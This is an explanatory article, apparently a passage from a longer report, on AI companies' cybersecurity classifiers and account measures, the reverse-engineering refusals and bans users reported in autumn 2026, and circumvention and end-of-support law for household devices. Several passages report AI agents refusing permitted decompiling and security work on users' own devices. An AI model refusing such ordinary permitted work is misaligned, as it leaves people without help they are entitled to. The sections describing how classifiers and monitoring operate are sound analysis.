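Anthropic runs classifiers on its more capable models that most often flag requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, when the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, the coding agent Claude Code sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice, and the session stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user changes the model. Users can also have Claude Code ask before it switches.

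In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic lists three kinds of request that may cause Claude to switch models: writing exploits, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Users can still search source code for vulnerabilities with the newer models.

This distinction favours manufacturers. A camera company can search its source code for flaws with a stronger model, while the camera's owner, who has only machine code, may have the same search sent to the weaker Opus 4.8. The rule makes some sense as a rough guide, because someone with a closed product's source code probably works for the company that makes it. But independent researchers, like owners, usually have to work from machine code, and they find many of the flaws that manufacturers miss.

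The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something in the user's project folder can cause a session to switch models at the first message. Anthropic says frequent switches during security work are expected and "not an account flag".

Opus 4.8 is still useful for this work. Bishop Fox's researchers decrypted a firmware image with Sonnet 4.5, an even older model. Many owners therefore lose some quality and speed in the switch but can still finish the project, and attackers still have a capable tool. Opus 4.8 also has its own safety checks, which can block the request completely.

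### OpenAI's measures against accounts

OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it activated additional safeguards.

According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, a suspicious request can trigger an extra automated check, which delays the answer or ends with a notice that the content can't be shown. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the check on every request from that account, and further suspicious requests extend the period. An owner who spends a weekend on a router's firmware could then find Codex slower for unrelated work on Monday. OpenAI says these notices don't by themselves mean that the user has broken its rules.

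According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software may temporarily lose access to some models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Everyone in an organisation can lose access if it doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may sometimes flag legitimate research, and people can appeal to its support staff.

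Anthropic's switch affects one session, while OpenAI's account measures can affect a user's later projects. Anthropic can also suspend accounts, so the companies differ more in how they say they respond to a flagged request than in what they can do.

### What users may do with their own devices

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids looking for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. It also forbids developing hidden tools for lasting, unauthorised access, and names firmware modifications as an example. But it does not prohibit legal security research on systems that the user owns or operates.

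Someone who analyses their own television's firmware is therefore normally within the policy. The permission doesn't extend to the servers the television contacts, because those belong to someone else. Azdoufal owned a DJI vacuum cleaner, for example, but not the servers that returned data from thousands of other homes.

A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits compromising "another's system or property" and attempting to infringe other people's intellectual property. The second rule could affect someone who copies a manufacturer's code.

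These rules depend on who owns the device. The classifiers can't detect ownership, so they can block work that the rules allow. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

### Verification programmes

Both companies also run programmes in which they check the person as well as the request. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its Cyber Verification Program. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet certain security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers with a paid plan can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access. The other two levels, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together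 with the US government.

*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access to OpenAI's models. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, with safeguards adjusted for work such as finding vulnerabilities and testing fixes. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for authorised research that includes testing exploits.

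Verification is a reasonable option for someone who analyses firmware professionally. It takes time, and participants give up some privacy because Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse. This monitoring is necessary because a verified person can still misuse a model or have their account stolen.

The programmes suit device owners less well. Someone who wants to remove advertisements from their television may have no security work to describe, and probably won't apply to a cyber defence programme for one evening's project. Neither company describes a simpler process for people who can show they own a device.

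### The refusals and bans of autumn 2026

In October 2026, some people who were using AI agents to alter their devices began to report that the agents would no longer help. Koebler collected their complaints on 10 November. One user wrote in a popular Reddit post that REA was unlikely to work with Claude, and another complained in a thread on the project's Discord server that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything". The evidence for most of the cases is users' own posts, which don't show everything a user asked the agent to do.

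VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) found reports of refusals from Claude users, but reports of bans only from Codex users. The earliest came on 12 October, when someone said OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried REA.

On 23 October a developer called log4j, who had used Codex to reverse engineer Samsung televisions, reported being banned for "cyber abuse". The developer estimated the loss at about $500 and said they had used the account only for reverse engineering on their own computer, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities. On 2 November another developer reported receiving a warning after asking Codex to review the security of their own code.

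Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied to the complaints in a post on 26 October. Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and resulted from "difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. When Cornelißen wrote about the post on 11 November, OpenAI had made no official statement and had not said how many accounts it had restricted or whether it would restore them. If the report of 2 November is accurate, the problem continued for at least a week after Gogineni's reply.

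Koebler argues that large AI companies are using the restrictions to protect other large companies from their customers. There is little evidence for this motive. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to analyse devices, said that every block he had seen on reverse engineering belonged to the "cyber" category. He thinks AI companies make their filters too strict because they are under pressure not to help criminals.

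Similar blocks occurred before REA became popular. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Cornelißen found complaints from September about blocked work on a user's own 3D printer and on an old game. The apparent crackdown in October may partly reflect how many people had just started reverse engineering.

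Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a project that made it easier to decompile games. Its author said the closure followed objections from other people who decompile games and had nothing to do with AI companies.

### An invented example of false alarms

Most sessions are harmless, so even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The following numbers are invented.

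Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It catches 950 malicious sessions, misses 50, and flags 49,950 harmless ones. Under 2% of the 50,900 flagged sessions are malicious.

The result changes greatly with the share of malicious sessions, even if the classifier stays the same:

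| Malicious sessions | Sessions flagged | Malicious sessions among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,090 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,900 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 59,000 | 9,500 | 16.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 95,000 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 140,000 | 95,000 | 67.9% |

A better classifier would help too. If 1 in 1,000 sessions were malicious and the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, almost half of its flags would be correct.

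The company's response to a flag matters as much as how often flags are right. In the first example, banning users after every flag would affect about 53 harmless sessions for each malicious one. Sending flagged sessions to an older model instead would cause much less harm. The company would need more evidence, such as a human review, before banning anyone.

Waiting for a second flag helps if the classifier's mistakes are random. Suppose the million sessions come from a million different users, and each user then has a second session. About 900 malicious users and 2,500 harmless ones would get two flags, so more than a quarter of the people flagged twice would be malicious. But the mistakes aren't random for someone who spends a week decompiling a television's firmware. The same work may trigger the classifier every day, so repeated flags add little evidence against that person.

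The real figures are mostly unknown. According to WaveSpeed, a company that writes about using these models, Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is close to the 5.09% in the first example, but it includes biology as well as cybersecurity and doesn't show how many flags were mistaken. The average can also hide large differences between users, since someone who analyses firmware may see flags constantly even if someone who only writes letters never does.

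Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms. As of September 2026, those categories didn't include cybersecurity, which is slight evidence that the cybersecurity classifiers raise more false alarms than those for the billed categories.

### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

Restrictions make misuse harder even when they don't prevent it. Attackers who lose access to the strongest models have to spend time and money finding another way to do the work, and some will give up. Companies that run their own models can also notice a series of attacks and cut off the people responsible.

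Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A criminal who expects to make money has good reason to persist, while an owner with a disconnected washing machine may throw it away. A researcher who can't finish an analysis may leave a flaw for someone else to find. OpenAI concedes in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

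The balance also depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that once a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, its developer can't withdraw it, and can't reliably monitor users, apply classifiers or ban people.

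In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the strongest open-weight model it compared. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has grown again.

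The gap also varies with the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on a test of developing exploits. Even so, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

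Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. This is probably true of abilities that open models already have. But closed models keep improving, so restrictions can still delay access to each new ability. AISI points out that defenders can use the delay to prepare.

How much a delay of six or seven months helps depends on the device. A manufacturer that still supports a camera could use a restricted model to find a flaw, then fix it and deliver the update in that time. An abandoned camera won't get a fix from its manufacturer, so the delay helps only if the owner replaces or isolates it, or if volunteers write new firmware, for which they may need the same restricted models.

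Some researchers are already moving to open models. Brown used GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank, and is buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules can change without warning. This also keeps his data private, and no company can withdraw the models. But running a capable model locally takes a powerful computer and some skill, which a professional researcher or a well-funded attacker is more likely to have than someone trying to repair an old television.

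## What the law says about locks, repair and the end of support

Even if an AI company lets its models analyse a camera's firmware, the law may limit what the owner can do with the results. Firmware is a computer program, so copyright protects it. Someone who buys a camera owns the hardware but not the rights to the code, and US law bans people from breaking some technical locks even on products they own. Newer laws in the European Union and Britain cover how long manufacturers must keep fixing a product, or at least what they must tell buyers about that.

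### The US ban on breaking locks

Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, the aim was to encourage copyright owners to offer their works digitally by protecting those works from unauthorised access. But the section's ban on bypassing digital locks covers locks on any copyrighted work, including the program in a lamp.

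U.S. copyright law, as set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's permission. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, and deliberate violations for profit are a crime.

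Not every obstacle is a lock in this sense. Anyone can recompute the checksum in Schlarp's webcam without the manufacturer's permission, so correcting it is probably not circumvention. The signature check in Schlarp's lamp is closer to a lock, but it controls which firmware the lamp will install, not who can read the firmware. A federal appeals court ruled in a 2004 case about printer cartridges that a measure doesn't control access to a program if any buyer can read that program another way.

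Courts disagree about whether breaking a lock is illegal when it has nothing to do with copyright infringement. One appeals court ruled in 2004 that homeowners could use a rival company's remote control with their garage door opener, because this infringed no copyright. The appeals court for the western states rejected that reasoning in 2010, in a case about a computer game. An owner who wants to be sure that breaking a lock is legal therefore needs an exemption.

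### Exemptions for televisions, routers, repair and research

The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can lift the ban for three years at a time for people it would otherwise stop from using a work lawfully. The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, when the Federal Register (2024) published them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* lists 22 classes, five of which matter most for household devices.

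| Device or activity | What the owner may bypass a lock to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smart televisions and streaming devices | Make lawfully obtained apps work with the device | No mention of removing software |
| Routers, modems and other network devices | The same | No mention of removing software |
| Voice assistants | The same, or remove software | The device must be designed for a home or office |
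| Consumer devices in general | Diagnose, maintain or repair the device | Must follow the original specifications or authorised changes to them |
| Security research on a lawfully acquired device | Test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith | Must avoid harm and mainly serve security |

In *Success in 2024 DMCA exemptions*, the Software Freedom Conservancy welcomes the router and television exemptions because they let owners install alternative firmware and use their devices for longer. The router exemption directly affects OpenWrt, a project the organisation supports.

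The exemption for televisions may not cover everything that owners did in autumn 2026. It lets them bypass a lock to install a simpler home screen, but unlike the exemption for voice assistants, it doesn't mention removing the manufacturer's apps. This doesn't matter if the television lets its owner switch off apps without breaking a lock, as Gupta's apparently did. Section 1201 also has a permanent exception for disabling software that collects personal information about someone's online activities, but only if the software gives no conspicuous notice and no way to refuse. A television maker can probably avoid the exception by giving clear notice.

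In US law, only the general repair exemption covers cameras, vacuum cleaners and washing machines. It lets an owner restore what the product originally did but not add something new. The equivalent exemption for cars and tractors also allows "lawful modification".

It is unclear whether replacing a dead server counts as repair. Someone who makes an abandoned camera show live video again has restored its original purpose, but perhaps not its original specifications, if those describe a connection to the manufacturer's service. A separate exemption covers this problem for video games, but there is none for household devices. Players may restore a game for personal use after its publisher shuts down the server that approved each copy. The shutdown counts once the publisher has announced it or the server has been off for six months.

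These exemptions remain in force until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the head of the office intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will need new evidence. The office is also considering requests for new or wider exemptions, including some for repair. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027.

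### Permission to act and permission to share a tool

The three-year exemptions to Section 1201 protect someone who bypasses a lock, but the statute explicitly excludes them as a defence for someone who supplies the tool. A separate ban covers making, offering or providing a tool or service that is designed mainly to break locks, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

A television owner may therefore be allowed to bypass a lock while nobody is allowed to give them the program that does it. This used to make the exemptions nearly useless to people who couldn't write such a program. Now an owner can ask an AI agent to write one for a single device, and nobody has to distribute anything. The company that runs the agent could argue that a general coding tool isn't designed mainly to break locks. The owner might still be breaking the law, since the ban on tools also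 covers their "manufacture".

Two permanent exceptions do cover tools. The first lets people bypass a lock to learn how a program exchanges information with other programs, if they need this to make their own program compatible. They may develop tools for this and share the tools and the results, but only to make independently written programs work together. The second covers tools made solely for security testing that the owner of the tested system has authorised.

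The Copyright Office has read the compatibility exception narrowly. Project DISCO describes a 2010 case in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted iPhone owners to be able to install apps from outside Apple's store. The office found that the exception didn't cover these owners because they hadn't done the reverse engineering themselves. On that reading, the exception protects the person who studies a device better than the many people who later use the result. A replacement for a manufacturer's control program, such as Humphries's for AirPort routers, fits the exception better than a tool that only removes a lock, because the replacement is an independent program that has to exchange information with the device.

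### Decompiling a program in Europe

Under EU law, decompiling a program normally requires the copyright owner's permission because it involves copying and translating the code. Article 6 of the 2009 software directive (2009/24/EC) removes that requirement when decompiling is indispensable for making an independently created program work with an existing one. The person must have a right to use the existing program, the necessary information must not already be readily available, and they may decompile only the parts needed for compatibility.

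The directive also restricts how people use the information they get from decompiling. They can't use it for purposes other than compatibility, share it unless compatibility requires this, or use it to write a program whose code is substantially similar to the original. Someone may therefore decompile part of a camera's firmware to write a phone app that communicates with the camera, but may not publish the whole decompiled program for general interest.

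Article 8 voids any contract term that forbids such decompiling or stops a user from observing, studying and testing a program while running it normally. In the United States, courts have often accepted decompiling for compatibility as fair use (a general exception to copyright), but they have also enforced licences that forbid it. The same ban in a camera's terms of use can therefore bind an American owner but not a German one.

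EU law allows decompiling for compatibility, but finding a security flaw is a different purpose. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System v Belgium* that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, even by disabling a function. The buyer may do only what the correction requires and must respect any conditions in the contract. A vulnerability can reasonably count as an error, but the case was about a function that didn't work properly, so the ruling doesn't settle whether buyers may decompile to find security flaws. Britain kept the compatibility rule after leaving the EU, but the 2021 ruling doesn't bind British courts.

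### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for almost all connected hardware and software on the EU market. It became law in December 2024, but most of it will not apply until 11 December 2027. The duty to report applies earlier, from 11 September 2026.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For serious security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report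 is due within a month of the initial assessment.

The reporting duty covers products that were already on sale, and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors and smartwatches as examples. The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. But the duty starts only when the manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw. Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, so most flaws that AI finds will never lead to a report.

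Some manufacturers will struggle to tell whether a flaw affects them. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former US government cybersecurity official who now works for the security company Finite State, as arguing that "The biggest obstacle isn't paperwork, it's visibility". McConnell points out that many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products. Finite State sells help with this, but the network stacks described earlier show that the problem is real.

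From December 2027, manufacturers will have to keep such a list, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. They will also have to report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, according to Hannes Snellman's *Obligations of Economic Operators*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles. If people will probably use a product for less than five years, the support period can match the expected use. Five years may not be enough for a product that normally lasts longer, such as a washing machine. The European Commission can set longer minimum periods for types of product whose manufacturers offer support periods that are too short.

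The Act will entitle buyers to see, before they pay, the month and year in which support ends. These rules apply to products that reach the market from December 2027, so a camera already in someone's home will generally never get a guaranteed support period under the Act. EU consumer law already makes the seller responsible for ensuring that the camera gets updates for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect, though the length of that period is open to dispute.

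The Act also requires products to protect their programs against changes that the user has not authorised. The wording refers to the user, whereas most signature checks enforce the manufacturer's choice. This requirement doesn't oblige a manufacturer to accept an owner's firmware, but it makes it harder to argue that EU security law requires a lock that only the manufacturer can open.

### Britain's rules and the US disclosure study

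Britain's rules are simpler and already apply in full. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required manufacturers of consumer connected products to avoid default passwords that are shared or easy to guess, publish a way to report security problems, and publish the minimum period of security updates, with an end date. The law doesn't set a minimum length for that period, so a company can promise only three months of updates if it says so openly, and buyers have to notice and choose something else.

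No general US federal rule requires manufacturers to support a connected product for a certain time or to tell buyers how long they will. In November 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published a study of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. For nearly 89% of them, the manufacturer's product page didn't state how long the product would get software updates.

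The study measured what companies told buyers about support, not how long they actually provided it. A manufacturer may provide years of updates without promising them, but buyers can't compare two cameras on updates they don't know about. The FTC's staff warned that failing to disclose how long a product will be supported could break US warranty law if the product comes with a written warranty, and that misleading people about how long a product will remain usable could also be illegal. Manufacturers that sell the same models in Britain already have to publish an end date for support there, so giving it to American buyers would take little extra work.

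| | Minimum support period | After support ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU, for products sold from December 2027 | Five years, or the product's expected life if shorter | No duty to fix new flaws; old security updates must stay available |
| Britain | None, but the manufacturer must publish its own | No duty to fix new flaws |
| United States | No general federal rule | No general duty to fix new flaws |

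Under the EU Act, manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. This would help people like the Trail of Bits team, who found the Bitdefender Box's update servers offline. The duty to report exploited flaws isn't limited to the support period in the Act's wording, so a manufacturer may have to warn users about attacks on an old camera that it no longer has to fix. A company that is about to close must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

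None of these product security laws requires a manufacturer to keep a server running or to unlock a device when support ends. A separate EU directive on repair, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, restricts the use of software to obstruct repairs. It covers listed products such as washing machines, televisions and phones, but not cameras or routers.

### An owner alters an unsupported camera

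Suppose a manufacturer stops supporting a camera that accepts only signed firmware, and shuts down the camera's server. The owner uses an AI agent to get live video working again on the home network, in the process finds a flaw that lets strangers watch through every camera of that model, and publishes the repair method.

| Act | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Observing how the camera behaves in normal use | Allowed | Allowed, whatever the licence says |
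| Decompiling the firmware to write a compatible app | Usually allowed, but a licence may forbid it | Allowed under conditions, whatever the licence says |
| Bypassing the lock to restore live video | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bypassing the lock to add a new feature | Probably outside the repair exemption | Disputed |
| Publishing the manufacturer's altered firmware | Illegal without permission | Illegal without permission |
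| Publishing a tool that breaks the lock | Often illegal | Depends on the tool, its purpose and the country |
| Looking for flaws in one's own camera | Allowed under conditions | Testing is allowed; decompiling for this purpose is disputed |
| Trying the flaw on strangers' cameras | Illegal | Illegal |
| Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer | Allowed | Allowed |

The owner's legal position is strongest if the camera will accept commands from a new app without any change to its firmware, because the owner then doesn't have to break the signature check or copy the manufacturer's program into the replacement. It is weaker everywhere if the camera won't work without altered firmware. In Europe, changing a program also normally requires permission, except where a lawful user needs the change to use the program as intended. Firmware written from scratch doesn't require that permission, but the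 owner still has to get past the lock to install it.

An owner who publishes their work should separate the explanation from the files. A description of the messages that the camera expects contains none of the manufacturer's code, and American and European compatibility rules leave room for sharing it. A ready-made program for defeating the signature check is much riskier to publish in the United States, even if everyone who downloads it has an exemption. Britain has an unusual rule that can cover published instructions as well as tools, but only if the publisher knows, or has reason to believe, that people will use them to make illegal copies. *You Bought It They Bricked It* recommends a similar boundary for AI-assisted projects, which is that they work on devices whose owners agree, write clean replacements instead of redistributing extracted code, and keep logins in place.

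US copyright law gives owners fairly broad freedom to investigate the flaw, provided that they test only their own camera, avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security. Connecting to a stranger's camera to confirm the flaw would break computer crime laws in all three places, even with good intentions. Azdoufal's experience with the DJI vacuum shows how easily a project on one's own device can lead to connecting to other people's devices.

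The owner can report the flaw to the manufacturer, if the company still exists, or to a national cybersecurity team. EU countries must have a team that helps with such reports. A warning that names the model and the class of flaw is generally lawful. Publishing a working exploit is less clearly lawful. British law, for example, makes it a crime to supply a program that the supplier believes others are likely to use for computer crime. The owner therefore has a legal reason, as well as the practical one discussed earlier, to leave the exploit out of the warning when nobody will fix the flaw.

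An owner who starts selling altered cameras in the EU after December 2027 may take on a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Someone who gives away replacement software outside any business generally doesn't take on these duties.

### Humphries's proposal to hand control to owners

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if manufacturers let owners take over when support ends. Humphries proposes this as a general principle. A manufacturer could stop supporting a device whenever doing so breaks no promise, but could not keep the power to make working hardware useless.

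The manufacturer could comply in any of three ways. It could leave the device able to work without a server. It could publish what other programmers need to write replacement software, along with any authorization that software needs to operate the device. Or it could make the device trust a controller the owner chooses, for example by letting each owner install their own key, as Google's Pixel phones do.

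A manufacturer that provides none of these would have to disclose that prominently to buyers before the sale. The notice would state which functions need the company's server, how long the company guarantees support, what may stop working afterwards, and whether the owner will get any way to take control. This requirement goes further than the EU and British rules, which give the buyer a date for security updates but don't require a list of the functions that may disappear.

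The proposal would not require companies to run free services forever, reveal secrets that belong to others, or reveal credentials shared by many devices. The duty would apply only where the device performs its main function locally, or where somebody else could reasonably supply a replacement without the manufacturer's continued help. A camera that records to a memory card clearly qualifies. Spotify's Car Thing is a harder case because it depends on licensed music.

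The principle also does little about changes during a product's life. Humphries complains that Samsung added advertisements to refrigerators it had already sold, and that BMW tried to charge for heated seats already installed in its cars. Both products were still supported, so a rule about the end of support would not have stopped either company.

Humphries argues that AI has weakened manufacturers' best excuse for not documenting their devices' messages, which is that the work is too difficult. If an outsider can recover a router's undocumented messages in a few days, the company that wrote them can hardly make that claim. The argument is persuasive for AirPort routers, which never depended on Apple's servers. It is weaker for a vacuum cleaner whose maps and schedules exist only on a server, because the manufacturer might have to write new software to make it work without that server. This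 would cost much less if the company planned for it before the first sale.

A non-binding introductory passage of the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that promises to keep fixing the product, but current law imposes no such duty.

### Objections to the proposal

Security is the most serious worry, because attackers can read published documents too. How much they gain depends on what the manufacturer releases. If it published the private key for 100,000 cameras, attackers could sign malicious firmware for all of them, so it is important to exclude shared credentials. The manufacturer can instead issue one last signed update that lets a person standing at the camera add their own key, without giving remote attackers a key they could use to sign firmware.

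Whether manufacturers should publish documentation is harder to decide. It would save attackers some work, but AI agents have already made that work easy, and most owners can't use an undocumented device once its service shuts down. Documentation would probably help attackers most with rare products that nobody has studied. Manufacturers can reduce that benefit by fixing the flaws they know about before publishing, which they should do in the final update anyway.

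A router with altered firmware might transmit too strongly or on frequencies reserved for others, such as weather radar. US rules require manufacturers to prevent users from changing the power and frequency settings on many Wi-Fi devices. The cheapest way to comply is to lock the whole device, but the rules allow manufacturers to lock only the radio settings and leave the rest open. In 2016, TP-Link settled with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, over routers that could exceed the permitted power. It paid $200,000 and agreed to work on supporting other developers' firmware.

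This is harder on very cheap devices, where one program controls both the radio and everything else. For those, adding a local mode or publishing the messages the device accepts makes more sense than unlocking the firmware.

Manufacturers may also not own all the code in their devices. A camera can contain a chip company's drivers, a licensed video format and another company's network stack, and the contracts may forbid releasing any of them. A duty to publish complete source code would often conflict with these contracts. Humphries asks for less than complete source code. A company can describe how to send commands to its camera, or let the owner's key unlock it, without publishing any of a supplier's code. The owner's software can often keep using the drivers already on the device. The licences for Linux and some other open-source parts already entitle people who receive the program to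 its source code.

Old drivers still have their original flaws, and a volunteer without the source code may be unable to fix them. Manufacturers could avoid some of this in later products by negotiating for the right to release the code when they choose suppliers.

The last objection, that most owners won't maintain what they receive, is almost certainly true. Few people want to look after a camera's operating system, and an abandoned replacement can be as unsafe as abandoned original firmware. It can also harm others, since criminals use infected routers to hide their traffic. But one volunteer project can maintain software for thousands of owners, as OpenWrt does, and such a project can't start if the lock keeps everyone out. Owners who do nothing would keep the locked device they already have, as long as unlocking remains a deliberate step.

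Bankruptcy is a bigger gap in the proposal than any of these. A company that has closed can't sign a final update, and its keys may pass to a buyer who has no interest in an old camera. The law could require manufacturers to prepare the handover before they sell the product, or to deposit the necessary update with an independent body that would release it if the company failed. Either requirement would add some cost to every device, even if its owner never needed the handover.
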